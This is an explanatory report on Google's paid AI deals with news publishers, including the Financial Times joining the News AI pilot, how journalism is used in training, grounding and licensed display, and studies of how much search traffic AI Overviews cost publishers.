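# Google's AI deals with news publishers and the Financial Times pilot

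## What did Google and the Financial Times announce in February 2026?

At a conference on 11 February 2026, Google said it would make more deals with news publishers over artificial intelligence, and the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, said it had just signed one.

Many readers reach news websites through Google's search engine, which has added AI features in recent years. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries shown above or among the ordinary search results. AI Mode is a conversational form of Google Search in which an AI answer replaces most of the list of links. Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them. People who get an answer from any of these may never open the articles behind it, so publishers have pressed Google for payment, more visible links, or a way to opt out.

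The conference, News in the Digital Age, drew more than 290 people from the news business to London, according to the organisers' recap, *News in the Digital Age 2026* (FT Strategies, 2026). Its hosts were FT Strategies, the FT's consulting arm, and the Google News Initiative, Google's support programme for news organisations. Sulina Connal, who heads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, helped open the day, and Jon Slade, the FT's chief executive, closed it. The recap covers Slade's thoughts on human judgement and trust but doesn't mention the deal. Tobitt (2026) covered it in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*, which quoted both speakers at length and ran on 16 February in Press Gazette, a British publication about journalism.

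Connal told the audience that Google was testing several kinds of deal, had announced some of them at the end of 2025, and meant to continue. She said more was coming on "a slightly more scaled approach", as well as "more focused deals that help ...". The headline mentioned only the focused deals, but she promised both. A scaled approach suggests similar terms for many publishers at once, while a focused deal suggests an agreement with one or a few publishers about a particular product. Connal defined neither phrase, and in the remarks that Tobitt quoted she gave no number of deals, date or budget, which makes the promise easy to keep. The only purpose she gave for the focused deals was a better product for Google's users, and she did not offer them as compensation for lost visits.

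She also asked publishers to help define "signature journalism" for an AI world. Ana Jakimovska, head of AI strategy at the publisher Mediahuis, used the same term that day for highly distinctive work, as opposed to routine "first-line news". Connal did not say that Google would pay for signature journalism and not for first-line news, though a publisher in the room might well have understood her that way.

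Slade said Google and the FT had signed "a deal licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects", but he also said, "We don't yet know precisely where this will take us." The deal was still a step for the paper, because shortly before 2026 Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping* had described the FT as having terms with only one maker of a consumer language model, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

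### Is the FT's deal part of the News AI pilot?

In the remarks Tobitt quoted, Slade did not name the programme the FT was joining. Tobitt grouped the deal with those Google had announced two months earlier with publishers including the Guardian and The Washington Post, and wrote that these deals were "believed to involve cash payments". In February, the FT deal's place in this group and the cash payments were both inferences, though good ones.

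The group is the News AI pilot, Google's paid programme with news publishers for testing AI features in Google News. (Google also runs a separate test, the AI contribution pilot, which pays websites when their pages contribute significantly to AI answers.) *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, by Google vice-presidents Stein and Zaidi (2025), introduced the News AI pilot on 10 December 2025. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, said the FT was not in the initial group, but that is a little too firm because Stein and Zaidi gave nine names and added "among others".

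Stein and Zaidi did not explicitly say that publishers in the pilot would be paid, but most readers would conclude this from two neighbouring passages in their post. In the first, they wrote that Google has commercial partnerships in which it pays for "extended display rights" and for delivery methods such as APIs. Extended display rights are Google's term for permission to show more of a publisher's content than ordinary search results do, and an API lets one company's computers send material directly to another's. In the second, they presented the pilot as a new commercial partnership programme.

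They also did not mention licensing, as Press Gazette noted in its running list of AI deals and lawsuits. Slade did use the word. The difference may matter because calling a payment a licence fee implies that the use needed the owner's permission, while calling it a partnership fee leaves that question open.

Google cleared up most of this on 15 October 2026 in *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* (石井, 2026), on the Japanese technology blog Jetstream, listed the Financial Times among the new members in Google's announcement, along with Axios, CNN and Forbes. A Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026), also said the FT had joined. Reuters reported that publishers provide "enhanced content rights" under these agreements and that Google pays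 them for their content, so Tobitt had been right on both points.

The February contract could reach beyond Google News, since Slade spoke of a series of pilot projects, while the October announcement concerned a single programme. Google also has publishers' work in NotebookLM, its tool for asking questions of a chosen set of documents. At the same London conference, the tool's co-founder Steven Johnson described its growing marketplace of content bundles, with The Atlantic and The Economist among the suppliers. Slade did not link the FT to that marketplace in the quoted remarks.

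### How does a news article get into an AI product?

Licensing journalism "into" AI projects could mean that Google uses articles to train models, to ground AI answers or for licensed display. The type of use determines when Google needs the text, what readers see and whether a link leads back to the publisher.

Training means adjusting an AI model using large amounts of text. Software cuts the text into short pieces and has the model predict each next piece. Whenever a prediction is off, the software slightly changes the numbers inside the model. The retailer story would be one document among a very large number. Fine-tuning, a later and narrower round of training, repeats the process on a smaller selection. Months afterwards, a new version of Gemini might mention the hidden debt when somebody asks about the retailer. From training alone, it could not link to the story, because the model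 contains no record of which article each fact came from. For the same reason, the FT could not easily have the story removed from the model.

Models sometimes memorise whole passages. In a lawsuit against OpenAI that Press Gazette recorded in March 2026, Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster alleged that ChatGPT had reproduced some of their content word for word.

Grounding means fetching current web pages when a person asks a question and basing the AI answer on them. On the Tuesday afternoon, someone asks Google why the retailer's shares have fallen. Google's system searches for current pages and gives the model the question along with passages from the FT's story and perhaps its rivals'. The model writes a few sentences, which appear as an AI Overview or in AI Mode with links to the pages. This process does not change the model. If the FT corrects the debt figure that evening, an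 answer on Wednesday can include the correction. A model that had only trained on Tuesday's version could not supply it.

Engineers also call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Publishers often object to training and grounding together. The Britannica suit covers both copying text for training and scraping pages live for answers. Penske Media, which owns Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025 and complained that every article it publishes gives Google more "training and grounding material".

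With licensed display, the FT signs a contract that allows Google to show more of the investigation than a headline and a snippet. The FT may also send the full text through an API, including the parts that only subscribers can normally read. Visitors to the FT's page in Google News could then read a short AI-written overview of the story, or hear about it in an audio briefing, with credit to the FT and a link to the article. Stein and Zaidi described these features in a December post, and two days later Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025) reported the first overviews in use. Technically, such an overview is probably close to grounding, since in both cases the model works from text that Google supplies. But the publisher has agreed to this use, and the overview introduces one identified article, whereas a grounded answer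 may be read in place of several.

A licence can cover any or all of these uses. The FT's 2024 agreement with OpenAI covers both grounding and training. Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* reported that it allows ChatGPT to draw on FT stories in real time and present a summary or quotation with a link, which is grounding. It also allows OpenAI to train its models on the FT's archive, including paywalled articles. Google also has arrangements that look more like grounding than display. Stein and Zaidi wrote that The Associated Press, the Korean agency Yonhap and others would supply real-time information for answers in the Gemini app.

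### What did the companies leave undisclosed?

Slade did not say which of these uses the FT had sold. Neither he nor Google gave the price, the contract's length or a list of the products it covers. The October announcement did not disclose the programme's financial terms either, according to Reuters.

Other members have disclosed only slightly more. When CNN joined the pilot in October, it said its agreement runs for several years, but *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* (Katz, 2026) notes that the network would not disclose the price, which Google products will use its reporting, or whether Google may train on it. The FT's silence therefore seems to reflect the programme's usual practice more than anything particular to the FT.

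Of the missing terms, training rights matter most. A publisher can remove its overviews from Google News by ending a display agreement, but it has no comparable way to remove what a model has already learned. In June 2026, Gehan's *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing* described Google as "tightening the screws" on publishers. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was asking publishers that joined the pilot for broad rights to use their content. The FT had signed at least four months earlier, and whether its contract contains such a clause is not public.

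### What did Connal offer besides money?

Connal spent much of her speech on changes to Google's products, which she credited to complaints from publishers. Preferred sources, the best established of these changes, lets people choose outlets to see more often in Top Stories, the box of news links at the top of search results. A chosen outlet still needs to have something fresh and relevant to show. Google launched the feature in the United States in the summer of 2025 and extended it to English-language users worldwide that December. The Guardian and other publishers now ask their readers to select them. Stein and Zaidi reported that people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources, and that people who pick a source click through to it twice as often on average. They did not explain the comparison. People who choose a source presumably like it already, so the feature may account for only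 part of the difference.

Subscription highlighting identifies links to publications the user already pays for and puts them in a separate row. Google chose the Gemini app for the first release, and as of February, AI Overviews and AI Mode were still to follow. For a paper like the FT, which depends heavily on subscribers, this could be worth more than a general increase in links because it reminds readers why they subscribe, though it does less to attract new subscribers.

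Publishers feared that readers would no longer see their names, and Connal replied that Google had added more links to AI Overviews. In December, Stein and Zaidi had promised more links within the text of AI Mode answers and short introductions explaining why a page might be worth visiting, though neither company effort guarantees that readers will click through to publishers' sites.

The December post had already covered preferred sources and subscription highlighting, so the product half of the speech contained little new. Connal said publishers had also asked "pretty consistently" for more control over how their work appears in search. They most wanted a way to leave AI Overviews without losing their place in the ordinary results. She told them that Google was still exploring this and that it was a "huge engineering project".

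## How much search traffic do AI answers cost publishers?

Publishers want a way to leave AI Overviews because they think the summaries keep readers off their sites. The best evidence for this is the experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which found that an overview removes about 40% of the clicks websites would otherwise get from the same search. Most searches in the experiment produced no overview, so the loss across all searches was between 15% and 20%. Publishers' traffic figures show losses about twice that size, and nobody has established how much of the difference AI answers explain.

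### What did publishers get from Google before AI answers?

For about twenty years, publishers let Google copy their pages into an index, the catalogue it searches when somebody types a query. Google showed a headline, a line or two of text and a link, and sold advertising around the results. Neither side paid the other for the pages or for the referral traffic, meaning the visits that reach a website through a link on another service. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Agarwal and Sen write that those visits can bring advertising revenue, subscriptions, data about readers and sometimes a lasting relationship with them. For a subscription paper like the FT, that relationship is probably worth far more than the advert beside one article.

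Publishers complained about the old exchange too, especially about Google News, but research tended to support Google. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews several studies of Google News. Other publishers' traffic fell when Google News lost its Associated Press stories, and Spanish publishers lost visitors when the service became unavailable in Spain. Google News's headlines mostly helped people find articles and sent them to publishers' sites.

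A reader who learns about the retailer's hidden debt from an AI overview may never visit the FT, which paid for the reporting. The law firm Steptoe, commenting on UK regulation, described AI answers as "more of a one-way street". Google has begun testing payments to websites that contribute to these answers, but most publishers still depend on readers clicking through to their sites.

The exchange was weakening before AI Overviews arrived, because Google had long answered simple queries in boxes on the results page. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm SparkToro that 49% of Google searches ended without a click to any website in 2019, 60.45% in 2024 and 68.01% in the first four months of 2026. The share rose by a little over two percentage points a year before 2024 and by nearly four a year afterwards.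 This is consistent with AI Overviews speeding up an older trend, but the figures don't show what caused the faster rise.

### How much traffic have publishers lost?

The best-known figures come from Chartbeat, a company that sells audience-measurement software and pools data from thousands of client websites. According to Tobitt, Press Gazette published Chartbeat data in January 2026 showing that Google Search traffic to publishers worldwide fell by a third in 2025. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) put the fall in page views from Google Search at 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, and the fall from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, at 15%. Chatbots replaced almost none of the lost traffic. Page views from ChatGPT referrals more than tripled, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' referral page views.

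The decline has since steepened to 40% year over year, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026), published in September. Two months later, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reported a similar loss at one large American publisher.

Some of the more dramatic figures measure click-through rate, the share of people who click a link after it appears on their screen, rather than total search traffic. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, so the Daily Mail did not necessarily lose close to 89% of its search visitors. *Measuring Google AI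 Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which the median member's Google Search referrals were down 10% from a year earlier over eight weeks in mid-2025.

Chartbeat's data has also supported Google. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that search had supplied a stable share of major news publishers' traffic over the previous year. That share included traffic from Discover, and it can hold steady while search visits fall if other traffic falls too. The two sets of Chartbeat figures therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest.

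None of these figures can show that AI answers caused the fall, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and updated its ranking system that August, and the update alone could have changed traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports worldwide data in which news publishers' direct visits fell after May 2024 along with their visits from search. People who type in a newspaper's address don't see an AI Overview first, so part of the decline probably had another cause, such as less interest in news. That explanation fits the latest figures less well. In the September 2026 report, Southern noted that publishers' direct traffic had grown while their search traffic fell faster.

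### Do people click less when an overview appears?

Data on individual searches provides more direct evidence. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 American adults who agreed to have the web addresses they visited in March 2025 recorded. They made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew repeated those searches in April and found that 18% produced an AI summary.

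People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

PPC Land reported that Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The method does have a weakness, since a results page in April may differ from the one a person saw in March. But such errors would mostly narrow the gap between the two groups, so they are unlikely to explain why it is so large.

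A more serious problem is that the searches with summaries differ from those without. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten words or more. Somebody who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website and will click through regardless of what else Google shows. But a person asking a long factual question might have read the answer in a snippet and left without clicking even if there had been no summary.

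A year later, Pew's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a statistical model that accounted for the length and wording of each query and for each person's usual habits. People were still less likely to click a result when an overview was present. For a simple query that was not a question, the odds of a click were about half as high with an overview, and the difference was slightly smaller for longer queries. The researchers still did not claim that overviews caused the difference, because the model could not account for everything people had in mind when they searched.

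The most quoted estimates come from search-marketing firms and are often given as a range from 34.5% to 54.6%. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, published the lower figure in April 2025. PPC Land dates the higher one to February 2025 and credits it to independent research. Ahrefs has since raised its estimate to 58% in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026).

Ahrefs compared 150,000 search terms that produced an AI overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational ones that did not. In December 2023, before overviews existed, the top result had a click-through rate of about 7.3% in the overview group and 7.6% in the comparison group. Two years later, the comparison group's rate had dropped to 3.9%. If the overview group's rate had fallen in proportion, it would have been 3.7%, but it was 1.6%, 58% lower.

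This is better than a plain before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that the two groups would have declined at the same pace without overviews. That assumption may be wrong, because Google does not choose at random which searches get one. Law says "correlates" when describing the main finding, which is a more careful claim than the title makes. The estimate also covers only the top result on desktop, while the tenth result lost about 19%. Clicks roughly halved even on searches without an overview, so something else was clearly reducing them too.

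Other methods give different estimates. The marketing agency Amsive put the average drop at 15.49%, according to Search Engine Land. The consultancy Seer Interactive found that unpaid click-through rates on searches with overviews fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, but rates for adverts on the same searches fell 68%. Clicks on adverts did not measurably change when Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, so Seer's before-and-after comparison probably picked up more than the effect of AI.

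### What happened when researchers hid the overviews?

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each participant installed a browser extension, and the researchers' software randomly assigned them to one of three versions of Google. The control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode whenever they searched. The researchers followed each person for up to two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

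The study assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should, on average, have wanted the same things from Google. A difference in their clicks should therefore come from the overviews. More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, so they were unlikely to be clicking to please the researchers.

The June 2026 revision, which PPC Land describes in detail, covers 68,089 searches, about 41% of which triggered overviews. On those searches, people made 0.37 clicks to outside websites when they could see the overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it, a reduction the researchers put at 39.8%. The share of searches with no outside click was 73% with overviews and 54% without, a relative increase of 34.5% (the match with Ahrefs' number is a coincidence). When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally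 often, as expected if the assignment worked.

A publisher's finances depend on all searches, including the majority without an overview. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, the control group averaged 0.52 clicks to outside sites per search and the group without overviews averaged 0.64, so overviews removed about 19% of clicks overall. Measured in clicks per person over the full two weeks, the loss was about 15%.

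The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page, where Google usually puts it. Hiding overviews that were lower down made no difference, though Google may place them there for different kinds of search. AI Mode seems to reduce traffic to websites more than overviews do. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, about a third fewer than the control group. But many of them dropped out or found ways round the extension, so the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

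Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the staggered release of Google's AI Overviews as a natural experiment. Google made the feature standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin doing so in the European Union until 2025. The researchers compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. After May, monthly visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

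This design can show causation if English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers tested that assumption in several ways and found no serious violation, though it cannot be fully proved. A comparison with Japanese articles showed a much larger fall of 16.53%, which they treat only as support for the direction of the effect. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the researchers' measure of referrals.

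Most of the gap between the 5% and 40% losses comes from what each study averages over. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the loss fell there, American visits dropped by about 13%, or somewhat less if overviews also reduced visits from other countries that got them later in 2024. That is close to the 15% to 19% loss that the experiment implies across all searches. Google has also shown more overviews since 2024.

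On these numbers, AI Overviews might account for about half of the 34% fall in Chartbeat's data. The comparison is rough, and the true share could be well above or below half. The experiment left out phones and counted clicks to every kind of website, and nobody has run a similar one for news alone.

### What does Google say in reply?

Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, gave the company's fullest answer in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). She wrote that total unpaid clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as visits where the person doesn't quickly click back. She argued that people were searching more and asking longer questions, and that overviews showed more links, giving websites more chances to be visited. She accepted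 that someone asking when the next full moon is may not click at all.

Reid also accepted that some sites were losing traffic. She said people were moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand writing, and that sites offering these were generally gaining traffic. She attributed the reports of dramatic losses to poor methods, isolated examples and changes that came before the AI features. She gave no figures for these claims.

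Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, made a similar case in London on 12 February 2026, the day after the FT conference. Tobitt quoted him as saying that Google's internal data showed total search referrals had "actually not decreased" but were going to "more disparate" sources. He said charts like Chartbeat's covered a limited number of publishers or a particular market. He suggested that some traffic might be going to "emerging news sources" that were more relevant in certain contexts.

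Agarwal and Sen's findings count against the claim about quality. They found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how often they left immediately. By those measures, the visits that overviews prevented were as good as the ones that remained.

It is less clear whether overviews make people search more. Over two weeks, participants without overviews made about five fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, but the margin of error was about 17. The experiment therefore found no clear increase from overviews, but it didn't rule out a useful one. Two weeks is also a short time for habits to change.

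Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, meaning those with more than 100,000 page views a day, according to Chartbeat figures reported by Axios. If visits were simply moving from large publishers to small ones, the pattern should be the reverse. But the figures don't necessarily contradict Venkataraman, because a small publisher may not be a new one, and a newsletter that started last year may not be a Chartbeat client. Reid's point about forums also has some support. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. However, Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most.

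### Can total traffic be steady while established publishers lose a third?

Suppose Google sends 1,000 visits a day to websites about current events. Ten established newspapers get 80 each, and a hundred small sites get two each. A year later, the newspapers get 53 each, and there are 235 small sites, which still get two each.

| Daily visits from Google | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
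| Ten established newspapers | 800 | 530 | −34% |
| Small sites | 200 | 470 | +135% |
| All sites | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

A chart of the ten newspapers would show visits falling by a third, while Google's total would stay the same. The visits have also become "more disparate", although no small site has gained readers.

Google's total is an even weaker measure of news traffic. Pew found that only about 5% of ordinary search results linked to news websites. If news sites get a similar share of clicks, publishers could lose a third of their search visitors and Google's total would fall by less than 2%. Reid could fairly call the total stable even if none of the lost visits had gone to an emerging news source.

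Overviews could also have reduced traffic to websites even if total clicks held steady. SparkToro estimates that the share of searches that led to a click fell from about 40% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, so Google would have needed about 24% more searches to send the same number of clicks. Reid says searches have increased, and if they grew that much, websites would have received about a quarter more visits at the old click rate. Google's claim is compatible with Agarwal and Sen's finding, because Google compares one year with the next, while Agarwal and Sen compare Google with and without overviews.

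Google could settle much of this from its own records. To test Venkataraman's claim, outsiders would need Google's monthly counts of clicks sent to sites, from before May 2024 onward, divided by country and type of site, with new and established news publishers counted separately from forums and video. They would also need the number of searches. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out that Reid's post did not disclose how many searches lead to a click or how many are answered by Google without one.

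The best evidence on whether AI overviews cause publishers to lose traffic would be any tests in which Google showed overviews to some users and withheld them from others. Technology companies routinely test changes this way, and Google's samples would be far larger than 1,065 people. Since a CMA decision in June 2026, Google has had to give UK publishers data on engagement with their own material in AI features, as the British Copyright Council notes, but data on a newspaper's own pages can't show where its former readers went.

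## What does the News AI pilot do, and who has joined it?

In the News AI pilot, Google pays publishers and uses their journalism to test two AI features in Google News: short written overviews of articles and spoken news briefings. The pilot grew from nine named publishers in December 2025 to more than 400 publications in October 2026, though those publications could belong to fewer than a hundred companies. Google and publishers argued over lost clicks during this period, but neither side has released figures showing that the features bring readers to publishers' sites.

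### How did the pilot grow?

The project became public almost five months before its launch. On 22 July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* reported that Google wanted to recruit news organisations for an AI licensing project, starting with about 20 national outlets. That number came from one person at an outlet Google had contacted, who spoke anonymously because the talks were private. According to MediaPost's *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative*, a Google spokesperson said the company was exploring "new types of partnerships and product experiences" but would not discuss specific plans.

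When Stein and Zaidi announced the pilot that December, they named Der Spiegel in Germany, El País in Spain, Folha de S. Paulo in Brazil, Infobae in Argentina, Kompas in Indonesia, the Guardian in Britain, The Times of India, and The Washington Post and Washington Examiner in the United States. Most are large national titles, as people expected after the Bloomberg report. They didn't say how many publishers had joined, so the pilot's size at launch is uncertain.

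The FT announced its deal in February 2026. Reach, which publishes the Mirror, the Express and many local papers, was the next big British publisher to join. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) dates the first report of that deal to 13 October. Two days later, Google announced that the pilot had reached 400 publications.

Besides CNN, Axios and Forbes, the October newcomers included much smaller American outlets. 石井 lists the South Carolina newspaper the Post and Courier, the non-profit Texas Tribune, Oil City News in Wyoming and the Illinois local newspaper group Shaw Media. Google had therefore expanded the pilot well beyond the national outlets it approached first, but not yet to Japan. The October figure is the latest public count.

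But one company can own many publications. Reach runs more than 120 brands in the UK and Ireland, according to PPC Land's *Reach deploys AI answer engine as UK publisher races to keep readers*. If Google counts each of them, Reach's contract accounts for about 30% of the pilot's 400 publications. If the other 280 belonged to companies with an average of four titles each, the pilot would have 71 contracts in total. The average of four is hypothetical, and Reach did not list the titles its agreement covers, so the real number could be well above or below 71. Comparing the 400 publications with the 20 outlets in the Bloomberg report therefore doesn't show that the pilot is twenty times its planned size.

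### What do readers see?

Google News gives each publication a page that lists its recent articles. The search consultant Glenn Gabe found the first AI overviews on The Washington Post's page the day after the launch. Search Engine Roundtable published his description of a heading that reads "Story previews", followed by a notice that AI is involved, the preview itself and a prominent link to the article. On the FT's page, an overview of the investigation into the retailer might mention the hidden debt and the fall in the shares, but readers would have to click through to the article for the documents and interviews.

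The overviews appear only on participating outlets' Google News pages, according to Computing's *Google launches pilot of AI-powered article overviews on select news*. To see one, a person has to open Google News and then choose a publication, which few people would do unless they already liked it. The overviews probably reach a far smaller audience than anything in Google's main search results, which limits how much they could help or hurt a publisher's traffic.

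The audio briefings are spoken AI summaries of the news. Google was experimenting with them in December 2025, and in August 2026 it let users of the Google News app on Android choose the topics. The briefings name their sources and link to the full articles, according to *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026). For example, a commuter could ask for business and football, hear a few minutes on each, and open the FT's story at work.

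Loew, who manages Google's work with websites in Search, added that the pilot's members make "deeper dives into key stories" possible, but she didn't explain how. Perhaps a briefing can mention a story from any outlet but go into detail only where Google has a member's full text. If so, a member's reporting would get more airtime than a rival's, which could benefit the member even if few listeners click.

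### What is Google paying for?

At the launch, Google mentioned paying partners for extended display rights and for delivery through APIs. Both make sense for article overviews. A summary reveals more of an article than a headline and snippet do, and a direct feed can supply text that is missing from Google's ordinary copy of the web page.

By October 2026, Google was describing a broader deal in which members provide enhanced content rights that allow it to develop new AI features, according to BNN Bloomberg. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) likewise describes payment for the delivery and use of content in developing such features.

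Unlike a display right, a development right covers engineers' work before the public sees anything, as well as what is eventually shown. For example, Google's engineers could use ten years of Reach's football reports to build a trial feature that answers fans' questions, then abandon it because the answers were poor. Reach would still earn its fee, but no reader would see its name or a link. Abu-Fadel noted that the companies had not committed to releasing the Reach experiments to the public. "Develop" could also include training a model, one of the permissions Google reportedly wanted from publishers in June.

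CNN's contract may also extend beyond Google News. Editor and Publisher's *CNN announces AI partnership with Google* says CNN's rights enable "experimental features in Google products". Sam Felix, the CNN executive in charge of partnerships, said the network would receive compensation for the use of its intellectual property "in connection with AI products", Katz reported. Neither phrase limits the deal to the two features now in testing.

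Reach's chief executive, Piers North, described decades of archived journalism as part of what makes Reach valuable to AI companies. Decades-old reports are of little use in overviews of new articles or briefings on the day's news. Google may want archives for features it has not announced, but North may also have been advertising to other buyers, since he said Reach was pleased to work with "those companies who recognise this value".

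The pilot's payments differ in purpose from most of Google's earlier payments to the press. Those came mainly through Google News Showcase, which has paid publishers since 2020 to feature their articles in Google News. *Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025), by Press Gazette's editor, puts the Showcase total at $1bn or more and says many people regarded it as a way to buy goodwill. A publisher is in a weak position when the buyer mainly wants goodwill, because the buyer can stop paying without losing a product. Publishers should have more bargaining power if Google comes to depend on members' text for its briefings, though no single member has much while Google can turn to 399 others.

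### How does the pilot differ from AI Overviews and the Gemini feeds?

Article overviews in Google News are easy to confuse with AI Overviews in Search. An article overview introduces one article from a publisher that has signed a contract. For AI Overviews, Google draws on pages in its search index and needs no pilot agreement, so it can use reporting from a newspaper that has never joined the pilot.

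Joining the pilot does not obviously change that. The announcement of the Reach deal did not mention AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini, according to Abu-Fadel, and Stein and Zaidi linked the pilot only to features in Google News. Going by these public descriptions, the pilot does not pay for the use of articles in AI Overviews. The separate AI contribution pilot does pay for that kind of use and includes roughly 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

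Google also buys news for the Gemini app. Stein and Zaidi named the Brazilian newspaper Estadão and the Indonesian news agency Antara as suppliers of real-time information, along with The Associated Press and Yonhap. Australian Associated Press (AAP, 2025) had announced a similar arrangement in August 2025 and said its journalism would make results in the app more useful.

An agency can use this kind of feed to send Google each story as it publishes it. If someone asks Gemini about an earthquake near Jakarta, Gemini can base its answer on Antara's latest report without waiting for Google to find the report on the web. This matters most in the first minutes of a story, when few web pages cover it and some of them are wrong.

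News agencies risk less in such an arrangement than newspapers do. They earn much of their money by selling text to other organisations, so Google is another customer, and they have fewer visitors to lose. Estadão, a newspaper, risks more because readers who get its news from Gemini may have less reason to open the paper.

| Product | Where people find it | Where the text comes from | Agreement behind it |
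|---|---|---|---|
| Article overview | A member's page in Google News | One article by that member | News AI pilot |
| Audio briefing | Google News app | Several news stories, with more depth from pilot members | News AI pilot for the added depth |
| AI Overview | Google Search | Pages in Google's search index | None needed |
| Gemini answer using a news feed | Gemini app | Stories sent by a news agency or newspaper | Separate supply deal |

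These boundaries may not last, because Google could use the development rights it has bought from CNN to put the network's reporting in Gemini, if the contract allows it. Readers would then have no easy way to tell which agreement covered the reporting in an answer.

### Do the features bring readers to publishers?

There is no public evidence on whether article overviews lead more or fewer people to open the articles. Google says the pilot explores how AI can "help drive more engaged audiences", and it promises clear attribution and direct links. But it has released no figures on how many people see an overview, how many then open the article, or how many would have opened it anyway. Abu-Fadel pointed out that Google and Reach also did not explain how they will measure their experiments.

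AI Overviews reduce clicks in Search, which is a reason for concern, but that result doesn't apply directly to Google News. When somebody searches for the retailer's debt, a summary can answer their question, but somebody looking through the FT's page is choosing what to read. A good preview might persuade them to open a story with a dull headline, or it might tell them enough to move on. Which effect is larger probably depends on the article, since a preview can give away nearly all of a short news item but not of a long investigation.

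Google's stated goal also leaves room for a result that publishers would dislike. Suppose 1,000 people visit a newspaper's page in Google News. Without overviews, 300 of them open an article and 60 read it to the end. With overviews, 200 open an article and 80 read it to the end. Among the people who open an article, the share who finish it has doubled, from 20% to 40%, so Google could fairly say that the audience is more engaged. The newspaper has lost a third of its visits. The FT might accept that trade, because people who finish articles are likelier to subscribe. Reach would probably lose by it, since it depends more on showing adverts to large numbers of people. (The figures are invented, and the real effect could be better or worse for both.)

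Audio is harder to judge by clicks. A person who listens while driving can't safely tap a link and may never have planned to read the article. The publisher benefits mostly from having such listeners hear its name and from whatever Google pays.

Loew reported that people had selected more than 600,000 different preferred sources by August 2026, up from nearly 90,000 the previous December, though this count doesn't measure visits to those sources. Google also began offering publishers a button that lets readers select an outlet from an article page, and selected outlets now get more prominence in AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as in Top Stories. Any website can benefit from preferred sources, whether or not it belongs to the pilot, so none of this is evidence that the pilot's overviews or briefings work.

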